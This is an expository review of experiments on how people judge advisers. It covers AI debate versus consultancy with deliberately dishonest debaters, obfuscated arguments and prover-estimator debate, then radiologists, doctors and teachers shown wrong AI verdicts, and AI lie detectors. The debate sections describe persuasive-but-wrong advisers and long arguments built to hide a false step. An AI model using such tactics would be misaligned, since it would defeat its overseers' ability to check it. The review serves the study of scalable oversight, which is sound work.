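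The results with human advisers show how much the assumption matters. Judges were right about 88% of the time with an honest consultant and 60% with a dishonest one. If they behaved in the same way with a consultant who was right in a share *q* of cases, their accuracy would be

0.88*q* + 0.60(1 − *q*).

At *q* = 0.5 this gives the observed 74%, and at *q* = 0.86 it gives 84%, the same as debate. If the consultant were right 90% of the time, the judges would be right only 85% of the time, so they would do better to accept every answer. Judges who knew that the consultant was usually right would probably trust it more, which would make them more accurate when it was right and less accurate when it was wrong.

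Michael and colleagues defend the even split as a worst case. If the raters whose judgments train an AI model can't distinguish true answers from convincing ones, the training rewards whatever convinces them. The resulting adviser might be right about most things and still be most persuasive on the questions where its raters were easiest to fool. Consultancy is a reasonable test of how people would cope with persuasive wrong answers, but a poor estimate of how often they would encounter them.

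Debate is a stronger defence if future advisers argue better. When Khan and colleagues made AI consultants more persuasive, an AI judge became less accurate, but when they made debaters more persuasive, it became more accurate. Human judges of debates were also less accurate with two less persuasive models than with GPT-4 Turbo. When Michael and colleagues replaced GPT-4 with skilled people, judges' accuracy likewise fell in consultancy and rose in debate, although neither change was statistically significant.

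### Whether a hidden story is a fair test

A more basic objection is that the judge is ignorant only because the story is hidden from her. The stories are about 28,000 characters long, so she could read one in under half an hour and would then understand it as well as her advisers do. A person supervising a very capable AI might have all the evidence and still be unable to follow the reasoning. Success with a hidden story shows that people can make up for missing information, but it doesn't show that they can make up for a lack of ability.

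The usual defence of hiding the text is that researchers can score a judge only if someone knows the right answer, and people who have read the story can supply it. The researchers used questions on which everyone who had read the story without a time limit had picked the same answer, while most people given only 45 seconds had got it wrong. The judge can't answer from her own knowledge, so any improvement must come from the advisers. Khan and colleagues also tested other differences between judge and debaters, using AI judges, and found little benefit. Debate generally didn't help when judge and debaters had the same information and ability, and it didn't help a weaker model to judge stronger ones.

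These failures can also count against debate, since they occurred in conditions closer to its intended use. Researchers can also score judges who lack expertise rather than access to a text. The discovery experiment used questions with known answers that most people lack the expertise to assess. *nyu code debates update postmortem* describes another test, in which people who couldn't program answered questions about code while two AI models argued for opposite answers. A researcher can establish what a program does by running it, but the judge can't learn to program during the session. High accuracy in such a test would be better evidence that people can supervise a system that understands things they don't.

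Hidden-story experiments are still useful as a minimum standard. If people could not tell an honest adviser from a dishonest one when a few sentences of plain English would settle the matter, they probably could not do so in advanced physics either. But passing the test doesn't show how far the method will scale. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* cites work by Engels and colleagues (2025), who compared four kinds of oversight game. Debate did best for a given gap in ability, but success rates fell in all four as the supervised system grew stronger.

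### Arguments too long to check

Debate depends on the honest debater being able to point to the mistake. Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano ran debates between people on counterintuitive physics questions and found that this can fail. As Michael and colleagues describe it, a dishonest debater could build a long argument from many small steps. Both debaters knew that the conclusion was false, but neither could say with confidence which step was wrong. Researchers call this an *obfuscated argument*.

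An argument might have 100 steps, all of which must hold for the conclusion to follow. One is false, but each looks 99% likely to be true, even to an expert. If the honest debater may challenge only one step, he has a 1% chance of picking the false one. In the other 99% of cases, his opponent defends a true step and appears to win. If the judge refuses to believe any long argument she can't check, she will also have to reject some true conclusions that need long arguments.

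Questioning the argument for longer may not help. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) gives conditions under which a person can verify an AI's claims through a series of checks. Its guarantees depend on how often a false claim passes a check and how often the person makes a mistake in the check. If a false claim has a 20% chance of passing each check and the checks are independent, it has less than a 0.2% chance of passing four. The procedure fails on an obfuscated argument because almost every check passes.

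*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) proposes changing the rules so that the honest side no longer has to find the flaw. One debater, the prover, breaks her argument into steps. The other, the estimator, only states how likely each step is to be true. The prover must then choose a step and claim that his estimate is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that step. In the example, the estimator can cast doubt on the conclusion without knowing where the mistake is, even if he gives every step a 99% chance of being true. If the 100 steps are independent, the chance that all of them hold is 0.99^100, or about 37%.

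But a sound argument may do no better. If all 100 steps are true but the estimator can't honestly put any of them above 99%, the conclusion still gets only 37%. At 99.9% per step it would get 90%, so a tiny difference in the estimates decides the outcome. The method therefore needs *stable* arguments, which roughly means that small errors in the estimates don't change the conclusion much. An honest estimator can defeat a false argument even without stability, but a true answer may lose if every argument for it is unstable.

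Obfuscated arguments were not a significant problem in the hidden-story experiments. Michael and colleagues counted a confusing debate as a cause of only 4% of the wrong judgments in human debates, and Khan and colleagues counted it as a cause of 9% in AI debates. Questions about short stories rarely give a dishonest debater the chance to obfuscate, because an opponent can often rebut a long, misleading argument with one line from the text.

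## Radiologists and teachers shown wrong AI verdicts

Several research teams have shown radiologists and teachers AI verdicts that the researchers knew to be wrong. These experiments measure over-reliance among people who had the evidence to reject the verdict, since a radiologist sees the same mammogram as the AI and a teacher checking an AI's mark has the student's work. By contrast, the judges in the debate experiments couldn't read the story, which helps explain why they sometimes accepted a false claim.

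### When the outcome becomes known

Developers train a diagnostic AI on a large set of old images, each labelled with whether the patient had the disease, and adjust the model until its predictions match the labels. In breast screening, the labels can come from what later happened to the patients. Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024), in *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, used two years of follow-up to establish which women in their test set were healthy. A radiologist reading a new scan has no such record. If she recalls a patient, a biopsy may soon show whether she was right, but if she wrongly clears one, she may not find out for years.

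*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) tested radiologists with CheXpert, a model trained on 224,316 labelled chest X-rays. The researchers point out that most chest conditions have no definitive test, so nobody often learns the correct diagnosis. Where a test does exist, whether a patient gets it depends on the radiologist's recommendation, which is the selective labels problem again. Without definitive tests, many of the labels behind such a model must be opinions rather than confirmed outcomes. The researchers therefore scored everyone against the average judgment of five experienced chest specialists, so a "wrong" answer is one that disagrees with that panel.

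### Mammograms with false ratings

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms with suggestions that the radiologists believed came from an AI, but that the researchers had chosen themselves. Each suggestion was a BI-RADS category, a standard rating of breast images that guides the next step in care. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

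The table shows how often radiologists gave the correct rating. The last column is calculated from the published rates, assuming they held across the final 40 mammograms.

| Experience | Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% | 62% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% | 64% |
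| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% | 71% |

A radiologist who copied every AI suggestion would have been right 70% of the time. The two less experienced groups did worse because they rejected about a fifth of the correct suggestions and still gave wrong answers in most cases where the suggestion was incorrect. Even the very experienced group, who averaged more than 15 years in the job according to RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), barely matched that 70%.

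Nobody read the mammograms without a suggestion, so the gap between the two middle columns does not measure how often people switched. BI-RADS also has several categories, so a radiologist could reject a wrong suggestion and pick another wrong one. The direction of the errors is better evidence of deference. When the suggested category was too high, the inexperienced group scored 4.0 on the researchers' measure of bias towards the suggestion, compared with 2.4 for the moderately experienced and 1.2 for the very experienced.

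*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* summarises a separate study in which 223 health professionals made simulated diagnoses and wrong AI advice lowered their accuracy well below its level without advice.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, warns against applying Dratsch and colleagues' figures directly to practice, because the system was simulated. The sequence of suggestions was also unusual, since the system was right ten times in a row and then abruptly became worse, with 30% of its suggestions wrong. Readers had reason to trust it at first.

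### Cancers that a real system missed

A pilot study led by Yan Chen of the University of Nottingham tested how a commercial AI's real mistakes affected people reading mammograms. Ten readers examined 60 mammograms unaided, then read them again six weeks later with the AI marking suspicious areas. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* (2026) reports that the AI had missed 14 cancers in the set. The median reader caught 71% of these cancers unaided, but only 39% with the AI's markings.

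Readers did better with the AI even on healthy scans that it had wrongly marked. The median reader correctly cleared 21% of these scans when working alone and 39% with the AI. In one case, six of the ten readers wanted to recall a healthy woman before they saw the AI's marks, and only two did afterwards. The AI had given the marked areas low suspicion scores, 35% and 10%, which may have reassured the readers.

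The study concludes that readers can dismiss the AI's false alarms but are vulnerable when it misses cancers. Both results could also occur if readers recalled fewer women in the second round, since they would then catch fewer cancers and clear more healthy patients, whatever the AI had marked. Every reader worked unaided first, so the design can't fully separate the AI's influence from a change in the readers' habits.

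Cameras recorded where the readers looked. On the cancers that the AI had missed, their eyes settled on a spot 0.44 times a second with the AI and 0.47 times without it, and stayed there for 0.54 seconds instead of 0.56. This fits the earlier finding that code reviewers overlook problems where an AI has not commented. But the changes are small compared with the 32-point fall in detection, so readers may have looked at some of the cancers and still decided against recalling the patient.

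### Why accurate predictions did not help on average

Agarwal and colleagues' experiment seems at first to show under-reliance on AI. In it, 227 professional radiologists read chest X-rays from past patients. Sometimes they saw only the image, and sometimes they also saw the patient's clinical history, CheXpert's predictions or both. For each medical condition, they gave the probability that it was present and said whether they would recommend treatment or follow-up. Beforehand, they learned how CheXpert's accuracy compared with radiologists' and saw its output for 50 example patients.

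CheXpert was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, although it was not given the clinical history. A formula that best combined its prediction with the radiologist's own would have been more accurate than 86% of them. Seeing CheXpert's predictions moved the radiologists' estimates about 18% closer to them but did not make the radiologists more accurate on average, whereas seeing the clinical history reduced their average error by 4%.

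The average combines benefits and harms that cancelled out. The predictions helped when CheXpert gave a condition a very low probability and did harm when it gave an intermediate one. They also improved the judgments of radiologists who were unsure and worsened those of radiologists who had been confident that the patient did not have the condition. Seeing a prediction could never make an ideal reasoner worse off, because she would know how much weight to give it, if any.

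The researchers explain the pattern with a model of how people combine evidence. Odds are the chance that a condition is present divided by the chance that it is absent. In simplified form,

log(final odds) = *d* × log(radiologist's own odds) + *b* × log(strength of the AI's evidence).

The strength of the evidence is how many times more likely the AI's prediction would be if the condition were present than if it were absent. An ideal reasoner gives both terms their full weight, so *b* and *d* are both 1. She also works out the strength of the AI's evidence given what she has already seen. The radiologists instead gave the AI's evidence too little weight compared with their own, which the researchers call *automation neglect*. They also made an error called *signal dependence neglect*, treating the AI's evidence as independent of theirs although both came from the same X-ray.

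Suppose a radiologist puts the chance of disease at 30%, which is odds of 3 to 7, and recommends follow-up whenever the chance is above 40%. The AI's prediction is four times as likely if the disease is present. If the AI picked up something she had missed, the right odds are 12 to 7, or 63%. If she gives the prediction half its proper weight in the formula (*b* = 0.5), she multiplies her odds by two instead of four and arrives at 46%. That is too low but still above 40%, so she correctly recommends follow-up. A radiologist whose only mistake was to underweight the AI would always adjust her estimate in the right direction, but not far enough, so the predictions could only improve her decisions.

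Now suppose the AI based its prediction on the same faint shadow that had already led her to estimate 30%. The prediction then adds little new information and should multiply her odds by perhaps 1.2, giving 34% and no follow-up. But she treats it as an independent opinion and again arrives at 46%, so the patient has an unnecessary follow-up. She relies on the AI too little in general but too much in this case. Because the same person can make both errors, both can be common even when the average is near zero.

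Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, unless radiologists can learn to avoid these errors, most cases would be better handled by either a radiologist or the AI working alone. Their results held under several other definitions of the right answer.

Practice might correct the errors, but the available field evidence can't show whether it does. Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, followed nearly 400 radiologists as a hospital system introduced an AI that detects blood clots in the lungs. The radiologists rejected 30% of the clots it flagged at first and 12% by the second year. They may have learned that the AI was usually right, or they may have started checking less carefully. Agreement would rise in either case. Patients' death rates did not change.

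### Doctors given faulty chatbot advice

A language model gives reasons for its diagnosis, so a doctor has more to check than with a mark on an image, but also more to be persuaded by. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial from 2025 with 44 doctors in Pakistan, who had all taken a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the doctors, the researchers had inserted errors into three of the six recommendations.

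Doctors given the faulty advice scored 73.3% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for those given the original advice. After adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. If both groups scored the same on the three unaltered cases, the faulty advice lowered scores on the altered ones by about 28 points. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, so even the 28-point average includes doctors who never saw the errors.

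The comparison group received good advice rather than none, so some of the difference may reflect help that the other doctors missed rather than harm from the advice they read. Earlier evidence suggests that this help is not always large. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 doctors scored 76% with a language model and 74% without one. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the unaided doctors, so the doctors who used it gained little from its good advice. The doctors in Pakistan, by contrast, followed bad advice too readily.

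Warnings may reduce the harm from wrong AI advice. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave advice from ChatGPT-5.1 to 72 doctors with AI training, and the advice again contained errors in three of six cases. Half of the doctors also saw the model's benchmark accuracy and, for each case, a traffic-light rating of the advice from three other language models. They scored 7.6 points higher than the rest. Since they saw both together, it's unclear whether the accuracy figure helped. The traffic light is also an AI verdict, so these doctors may have scored higher by following it rather than by judging the advice better themselves.

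### A mark of five out of ten

In the medical experiments, a professional might accept a wrong verdict because the case was hard. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, removed most of that difficulty. They showed 1,339 Greek teachers a student's exercise with five answers, a list stating which answers were correct, and a suggested mark of five out of ten. The suggestion was too harsh for some teachers' exercises, which had four correct answers and deserved eight, and too lenient for others, which had one correct answer and deserved two. The researchers told each teacher, at random, that the mark came from a colleague or an algorithmic grading system.

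Teachers then gave their own mark. The table shows the average distance between their mark and the fair one. Accepting the suggestion unchanged would give a distance of three.

| Fair mark | Suggested mark | Average distance when the source was a colleague | Average distance when the source was an AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 5 | 1.38 | 1.58 |
| 2 | 5 | 1.93 | 1.81 |

When the mark was too harsh, the AI label increased the distance by 0.30 of a mark (95% confidence interval 0.10 to 0.50) after adjustment for differences between teachers. This is the paper's headline 22% increase. The unadjusted averages differ by 0.20 of a mark, or 14%. When the mark was too lenient, the label made no significant difference, though the estimate is imprecise.

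The label's effect was small compared with the distance that remained when teachers thought a colleague had given the mark. They may have anchored on any number they saw, or they may have had their own views about what four correct answers deserved. Nobody marked the work without a suggestion, so the experiment can't show how much of the distance the suggestion caused. It does show that teachers deferred more when the suggestion was labelled as an algorithm's, but by less than a third of a mark.

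It is also unclear why harshness mattered. Megalokonomou told Dolan (2026), in *Teachers say they distrust AI but still accept its harsh grading mistakes*, that teachers rated the AI as less fair, less competent and less accountable than a colleague, yet deferred to it more. The paper suggests that teachers take strictness as a sign of ability, and it attributes 73% of the label's effect to perceived ability and 47% to perceived responsibility. These shares total more than 100%, so they must overlap. The explanation also requires that the AI label raised teachers' opinion of the grader's ability, but elsewhere the paper reports that they rated the human higher in both scenarios. Teachers also gave the ratings after choosing their marks, so some may have been justifying their choices.

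Monash Business School's *AI blind spot* (2026) describes teachers who were confident with technology, younger teachers and those with postgraduate degrees as the least likely to challenge a harsh AI mark. Among teachers confident with technology, the AI label increased the distance from the fair mark by 0.49, while among the rest the effect was small and not significant. Humanities teachers showed an effect of 0.53, and science and mathematics teachers showed no detectable effect.

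An effect that is significant in one group but not in another does not establish that the groups differ. Goulas and colleagues advise caution because the confidence intervals overlap in some comparisons. Teachers rated their own technological skill, and the median was 4 on a scale from −5 to 5, so many in the less confident group may still have considered themselves capable. The result is a good reason to doubt that familiarity with technology makes people more vigilant, but weak evidence that it makes them less vigilant.

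### Judging an employee who refuses to help

A teacher can check whether an AI's mark is fair by counting the correct answers, but many judgments about conduct can't be checked this way. *When humans hesitate, do we trust AI?* describes two experiments about an employee who refuses to help a colleague with a reputation for selfishness. The researchers chose this case because most people call the refusal neither good nor bad, so a participant's response to a verdict would not merely reflect whether she already agreed with it.

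In the first experiment, participants rated the employee's refusal, and most ratings were close to neutral. They then saw a verdict from a human or AI manager, who judged the refusal either good or bad. Participants were somewhat less willing to accept a negative verdict than a positive one, but whether the verdict came from a person or an AI made no significant difference.

In the second experiment, two managers disagreed about whether the refusal was good. Participants preferred the AI's verdict when an AI judged the refusal good and a human judged it bad. They had no clear preference when those verdicts were reversed, or when both managers were human or both were AIs. Neither a general liking for algorithms nor a general distrust of them explains these results, because either would have led participants to favour the same type of manager in both mixed pairs.

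The researchers suggest that a human manager who approves of the refusal may seem to be endorsing revenge, while an AI that gives the same verdict seems to be applying a rule impersonally. They did not measure what participants thought about motives, so this explanation is a guess. The preference was also just one result among several comparisons, and it needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it much.

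Teachers gave the AI more credit when it was harsh, whereas these participants favoured it when it was the more forgiving of two judges. The tasks differ too much for either result to refute the other, but together the results count against a simple rule that people defer to machines because they associate them with strictness.

### Whether expertise protects

The evidence that expertise helps people resist wrong suggestions is strongest in radiology. In Dratsch and colleagues' study, very experienced readers were right more than twice as often as inexperienced ones when the suggestion was wrong. They also did at least as well as the other readers when it was right, so they were not simply distrusting every suggestion. A reader who can work out the answer herself will agree with most correct suggestions and has her own answer to compare with the wrong ones.

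*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* found an even sharper contrast between experience levels when nine readers looked for bulging arteries in brain scans. Of the scans on which the AI raised false alarms, inexperienced readers rated 63% as unremarkable when working alone, but only 23% after seeing the AI's results. Moderately experienced readers went from 60% to 47%, and very experienced readers stayed at 63%. Each group contributed only 30 readings in each condition, so a larger test may find that false alarms sway very experienced readers too.

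Other results show that the protection is limited. When the suggestion was wrong, more than half of the very experienced mammogram readers' ratings were also wrong. Agarwal and colleagues cite a later analysis of their data by Yu and others, which found that neither radiologists' characteristics nor their unaided accuracy predicted whether the AI would help them. Some radiologists who used the blood-clot detector rejected half of what it flagged, while others rejected almost nothing. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues found the highest agreement among those who engaged with it moderately.

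The teachers provide a different kind of evidence because they needed little expertise. Any adult could have counted the ticks on the list, yet the AI label still made a difference. Expertise helps people who would otherwise defer because they can't work out the answer, but it can't help those who know the answer and still give weight to the AI's verdict.

There is less evidence about the effect of knowing about AI. The doctors in Pakistan had taken a 20-hour course on language models and still did worse when given faulty advice. But every doctor in the trial had taken the course, so untrained doctors might have done even worse.

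## AI lie detectors and what people are told about their accuracy

Developers can train an AI lie detector on statements they know to be true or false, so it may have learned from ground truth, but its users can't check its verdicts. A radiologist who doubts an AI's verdict can look at the mammogram again, whereas someone who doubts a lie detector usually has only the speaker's words to go on, and people do little better than chance at telling lies from truths. How far users defer to the detector depends largely on what they are told about it.

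### A machine that seemed to read attitudes

Jones and Sigall (1971), in *The Bogus Pipeline*, suspected that people gave polite answers when researchers asked how they felt about others, so they used a fake measuring machine to encourage honest ones. Their premise was that "no one wants to be second-guessed by a machine". If a participant thinks a device can measure her true attitude, she should try to predict its reading accurately, even when the reading is unflattering.

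The researcher connects the participant to a device that supposedly reads her feelings from signals in her body, and convinces her that it works, sometimes by secretly obtaining some of her answers beforehand and rigging the dial to match them. The researcher then asks her to predict what the device will show about a sensitive attitude, and records her prediction as the measure of that attitude.

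The polygraph's reputation made the device easier to believe in. Jones and Sigall thought many claims for polygraphs were unfounded, but that polygraphs could still deter criminals who believed in them. They retell a story about a prince who told a group of suspects that a donkey would bray when the guilty man pulled its tail. The prince had dusted the tail with black powder, and he accused the one man whose hands were clean. That man had not touched the tail because he believed the donkey would expose him.

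Across four experiments, people attached to the bogus pipeline device were more willing to express negative feelings about groups such as Black people and people with physical disabilities. In 1971, Sigall and Page found that white participants attached to it also attributed more negative traits to Black people, according to *The Bogus Pipeline and Motivations to Respond Without Prejudice* (Plant, Devine and Brazy, 2003).

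Many researchers took these answers to be people's true attitudes. Jones and Sigall were less sure, because the device might have drawn attention to the emotional side of a mixed attitude instead of preventing lies. The psychologist Thomas Ostrom criticised the method in 1973, and Jones and Sigall replied in *Where there is ignis, there may be fire* (1973) that it was still useful in certain settings for reducing people's tendency to give socially acceptable answers.

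Plant and colleagues suggest that both sets of answers can be sincere. A person may reject a stereotype but know that it sometimes comes to mind. If she thinks the machine will detect these reactions every time, she should predict that it will show some bias, even though she answered a private questionnaire honestly. In their study of 189 students, the effect of the machine depended on why each student wanted to avoid prejudice. This fits their explanation better than the idea that everyone was hiding prejudice.

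Participants in these studies predicted a verdict instead of adopting one, so they did not strictly defer. But the studies show that people change their answers when they believe a machine has access to the truth, even when it does not. Brigham and colleagues also reported in 1974 that many participants kept insisting the machine was accurate after learning that it was not.

### Who asks for a verdict and who follows it

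Modern lie detectors are somewhat more accurate than chance. In *Lie detection algorithms disrupt the social dynamics of accusation behavior* (von Schenk, Klockmann and colleagues, 2024), 768 people each wrote a true and a false statement about their weekend plans, and could earn £2 if a later reader believed the false one. The researchers trained a language model on some of the statements and tested it on the rest. It classified 67% of the test statements correctly, including 81% of the lies but only 53% of the true statements.

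Another 2,040 people each judged one statement, knowing that half of the statements were lies. A correct judgment earned them 50p, but calling a statement a lie cost its author money. A quarter of the judges had no algorithm, and a quarter saw its verdict automatically. The rest could ask for the verdict for 5p, though half of them would find it unavailable and get their money back. Judges who had access to the algorithm were told only that it did better than people on average.

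Judges without the algorithm were right 46% of the time and called 19% of the statements lies. Judges who automatically saw the algorithm's verdict were right 56% of the time, but would have been right 67% of the time if they had always accepted it. About a third of judges who had the choice asked for the verdict. Those who received it followed it 88% of the time, compared with 57% for those who saw it automatically.

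Judges who were automatically shown the verdict accepted 87% of "truth" verdicts but only 40% of "lie" verdicts. Most of them would have believed the author without a verdict, so the lower figure doesn't necessarily show strong resistance to accusations. The table shows how often judges called the statement a lie. Its "no verdict" figures come from judges who had no algorithm and from those who asked for a verdict but could not get one.

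| How judges got the verdict | No verdict | After a "truth" verdict | After a "lie" verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatically | 19% | 13% | 40% |
| By paying for it | 28% | 6% | 85% |

Unaided judges did no better than chance, so they would plausibly have been equally suspicious of the statements in both columns. If so, about 19 judges in 100 in the automatic group would have made an accusation without the algorithm. A "truth" verdict changed the minds of about 6 of those 19, or a third, and a "lie" verdict changed the minds of about 21 of the other 81, or a quarter. These switch rates are much closer together than the shares of judges who agreed with each verdict, which were 87% for "truth" and 40% for "lie". Among those who paid, both switch rates are about 80%. Most of the apparent resistance to accusations therefore comes from people's initial inclination to believe the statements.

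The gap is much larger between judges who paid for the verdict and judges who did not ask for it. About a third of the automatic group would presumably have paid. If they reacted as the paying judges did, the other two-thirds must have made accusations after about 20% of "lie" verdicts and 16% of "truth" verdicts. They would have almost ignored the algorithm, as von Schenk and colleagues conclude. But this assumes that paying does not itself make people more likely to follow advice. The researchers acknowledge that a free algorithm might attract more users who feel less committed to its verdicts.

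Judges were more likely to ask for the algorithm's verdict if they thought it was better at detecting lies than the average person or than they were, and if they thought it made few false accusations. Their estimate of its overall accuracy did not predict whether they asked, perhaps because those who thought it was accurate also tended to think they could outperform it.

### Hiding or disclosing a poor record

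If people decide by comparison, telling them how accurate the machine is should help. *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (Bhattacharya, Dugar and colleagues, 2024) tested this with transcripts of *To Tell the Truth*, a 1950s American game show in which three contestants claim to be the same person and two are lying. The AI model GPT-4 guessed who was telling the truth in 132 episodes and was right 56% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing.

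They then chose three sets of five transcripts. The AI had guessed one right in the first set, two in the second and three in the third. Each of the 545 participants read one set, guessed who was telling the truth, and then saw the AI's guesses and could adopt any of them. Half also learned how many of the five the AI had got right.

The table shows how often participants adopted an AI guess that differed from their own, as a share of all transcripts. This is lower than the switch rate used elsewhere, which is a share of only the transcripts where the participant and the AI disagreed. The last two columns show how much accuracy changed, in percentage points.

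| Adviser's accuracy | Adopted its guess, accuracy hidden | Adopted its guess, accuracy disclosed | Change in accuracy, hidden | Change in accuracy, disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 22% | 14% | −5 | 0 |
| 40% | 24% | 17% | −2 | +2 |
| 60% | 25% | 23% | +10 | +10 |

When the accuracy was hidden, people relied on all three advisers about equally. On average they expected an AI to get three of the five right, so they treated every adviser as if it were the best one. This expectation did no harm when it was correct, but the weakest adviser made people significantly less accurate than they had been on their own unless they were told its accuracy.

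Disclosing the AI's accuracy did not produce calibrated trust, however. People who knew that the AI was right only 20% of the time still adopted its guess for 14% of the transcripts, although random guessing would have been more accurate. With the most accurate AI, participants' final answers were right 48% of the time when its accuracy was hidden and 46% when it was disclosed, but accepting every guess would have made them right 60% of the time. Disclosure is of limited help to people who overestimate their own accuracy, and participants were about 60% confident in their own guesses but right only 37% of the time.

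The disclosed figure was also unusually informative because it described the exact five guesses participants were considering. Sellers of a real product would more likely advertise its accuracy on a test set, which might be easier or harder than the user's own cases.

The timing of advice may matter too. Bhattacharya and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Serra-Garcia and Gneezy in which people watched contestants on another game show and tried to predict who would cooperate. Warnings from an algorithm helped more when people saw them before watching the videos than afterwards, once they had formed a view.

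### Confident accusations

A detector can also report how confident it is in a verdict. Loconte, Monaro and colleagues (2025), in *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments*, expected people to follow an accurate model more closely when it was confident, but found that people followed it less closely.

Each of the 373 participants judged whether ten statements about surgery, car accidents or missed deadlines at work were true. They saw verdicts from an invented AI model that the researchers described as either 54% or 89% accurate, and the verdicts were correct at roughly the stated rate. The verdicts and the participants' own ratings used the same scale, from −50 (certainly a lie) to 50 (certainly true). Participants gave their ratings with a slider that started at zero.

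People's ratings were on average 19 points nearer the "true" end than the AI's after a "lie" verdict, but only 5 points nearer the "lie" end after a "truth" verdict. After either verdict, their ratings were about 5 points closer to the AI's with the 89% model than with the 54% model. The gap between their ratings and the AI's widened as the AI became more confident, especially when its verdict was "lie".

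As in the weekend experiment, an inclination to believe people explains much of the asymmetry. The AI's verdicts lay about 25 points from the middle of the scale on average, so participants' ratings must have averaged about −5 after a "lie" verdict and 19 after a "truth" verdict. The same averages would result if people leaned 7 points towards believing every statement and then moved 12 points in whichever direction the AI indicated, which would mean that both verdicts had equal influence.

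The effect of confidence may be partly an artefact of the slider. A participant who left it near zero would differ from a hesitant verdict by about 5 points and from a very confident one by about 45, even without objecting to the confidence. Loconte and colleagues suggest that people may have been more comfortable with moderate ratings. One of their more specific findings, that the effect of confidence depended jointly on the model's accuracy and the type of verdict, disappeared when they restored 120 people excluded mostly for failing attention checks.

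The researchers assigned the AI's confidence at random, so a very confident verdict from the 54% model was no more likely to be right than one given with low confidence. Participants couldn't have known this, but they had some reason to be suspicious, since a model that is wrong almost half the time should rarely give very confident verdicts.

Even so, people lost accuracy by departing from the better model. Given a random true statement and a random lie, participants would have rated the true one higher 76% of the time, and the 89% model would have done so 90% of the time. On the same measure, participants scored 57% with the weaker model and the model itself scored 54%, a difference that could be due to chance. People who thought they were better than the AI at spotting lies departed from it more. Loconte and colleagues also cite a 2021 experiment by Kleinberg and Verschuere in which an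 algorithm detected lies with 69% accuracy, but only at chance level when people could overrule it.

### Why an accusation may need more evidence

These experiments mostly score a judge on accuracy, which treats a false accusation and a missed lie as equally bad. A judge who thinks a false accusation is worse has reason to demand more evidence before making one. If *p* is the chance that the statement is a lie, and a false accusation does *k* times as much harm as a missed lie, she should accuse only when

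*k* < *p*/(1 − *p*).

When von Schenk and colleagues' algorithm called a statement a lie, it was right 63% of the time. The judge should therefore reject the verdict if she thinks a false accusation is more than about 1.7 times as bad as a missed lie. Accepting the verdict would raise her expected earnings by only about 13p, with a 37% chance of taking money from someone who had told the truth. A judge who rejects it has under-relied on the algorithm by the usual definition, but she may have acted well. With a detector that is right 89% of the time, a false accusation would have to be about eight times as bad as a missed lie to justify rejecting the verdict.

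Accusations are also less likely to be right when lies are rare. Suppose one statement in ten is a lie and the same algorithm judges 1,000 statements. It flags 81 of the 100 lies and 424 of the 900 true statements, so only 16% of its accusations are correct. Its "truth" verdicts are right 96% of the time. Participants in the experiments were told, directly or indirectly, that lies were common, but a habit of doubting accusations may help them elsewhere. It would matter in border control, for example, where such algorithms have been pilot-tested on asylum seekers, according to von Schenk and colleagues.

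The communication researcher Timothy Levine describes this habit in his truth-default theory, which holds that people assume others are honest until something makes them suspicious. Fear of harming an innocent person is a separate explanation, but the evidence for it is weaker. Loconte and colleagues did not tell participants that an accusation would have consequences for the author, yet participants still leaned towards belief.

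The judges who paid for the algorithm's verdict made many more accusations once they had it. Von Schenk and colleagues raise the possibility that accusing someone might also be easier when people can put some of the blame on a machine. A simpler explanation is that these judges paid for the verdict because they meant to use it. Blame-shifting should make "lie" verdicts more influential than "truth" verdicts, but the two seem to have influenced these judges about equally. The guilt that people expected to feel about a false accusation also did not predict whether they asked for the verdict.

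### Preferring algorithms, avoiding them and believing their advertised accuracy

In 2015 Dietvorst and colleagues described *algorithm aversion*, people's tendency to avoid an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes. In 2019 Logg and colleagues described *algorithm appreciation*, a preference for advice from an algorithm over advice from a person. The two are compatible if people start with a good opinion of algorithms and lose it when they see errors. In the 2026 chatbot experiments, people who saw the correct answers showed this pattern.

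How highly people regard an AI at first also depends on the task. In *Do Humans Trust Advice More if it Comes from AI?*, Vodrahalli, Daneshjou and colleagues (2022) gave people identical advice, labeled as coming from either a human or an AI, and described both sources as 80% accurate. The advice was actually the average of about 50 people's answers. The table shows how often participants changed their answer by a noticeable amount after seeing the advice.

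| Task | Labelled human | Labelled AI |
|---|---|---|
| Dating a painting | 46% | 52% |
| Recognising a city | 48% | 55% |
| Estimating someone's income | 42% | 48% |
| Detecting sarcasm | 40% | 34% |

Participants tended to think that AI was better at the first three tasks and people were better at detecting sarcasm. Among those who changed their answers, the label did not significantly affect the size of the change. The label also had almost no effect on how often 37 dermatologists changed their answers when deciding whether to take a biopsy. These effects are modest, as was the effect of an AI label on the Greek teachers' marks. Lie detection may be more like detecting sarcasm than dating a painting, which would help explain why so many people ignored the algorithm.

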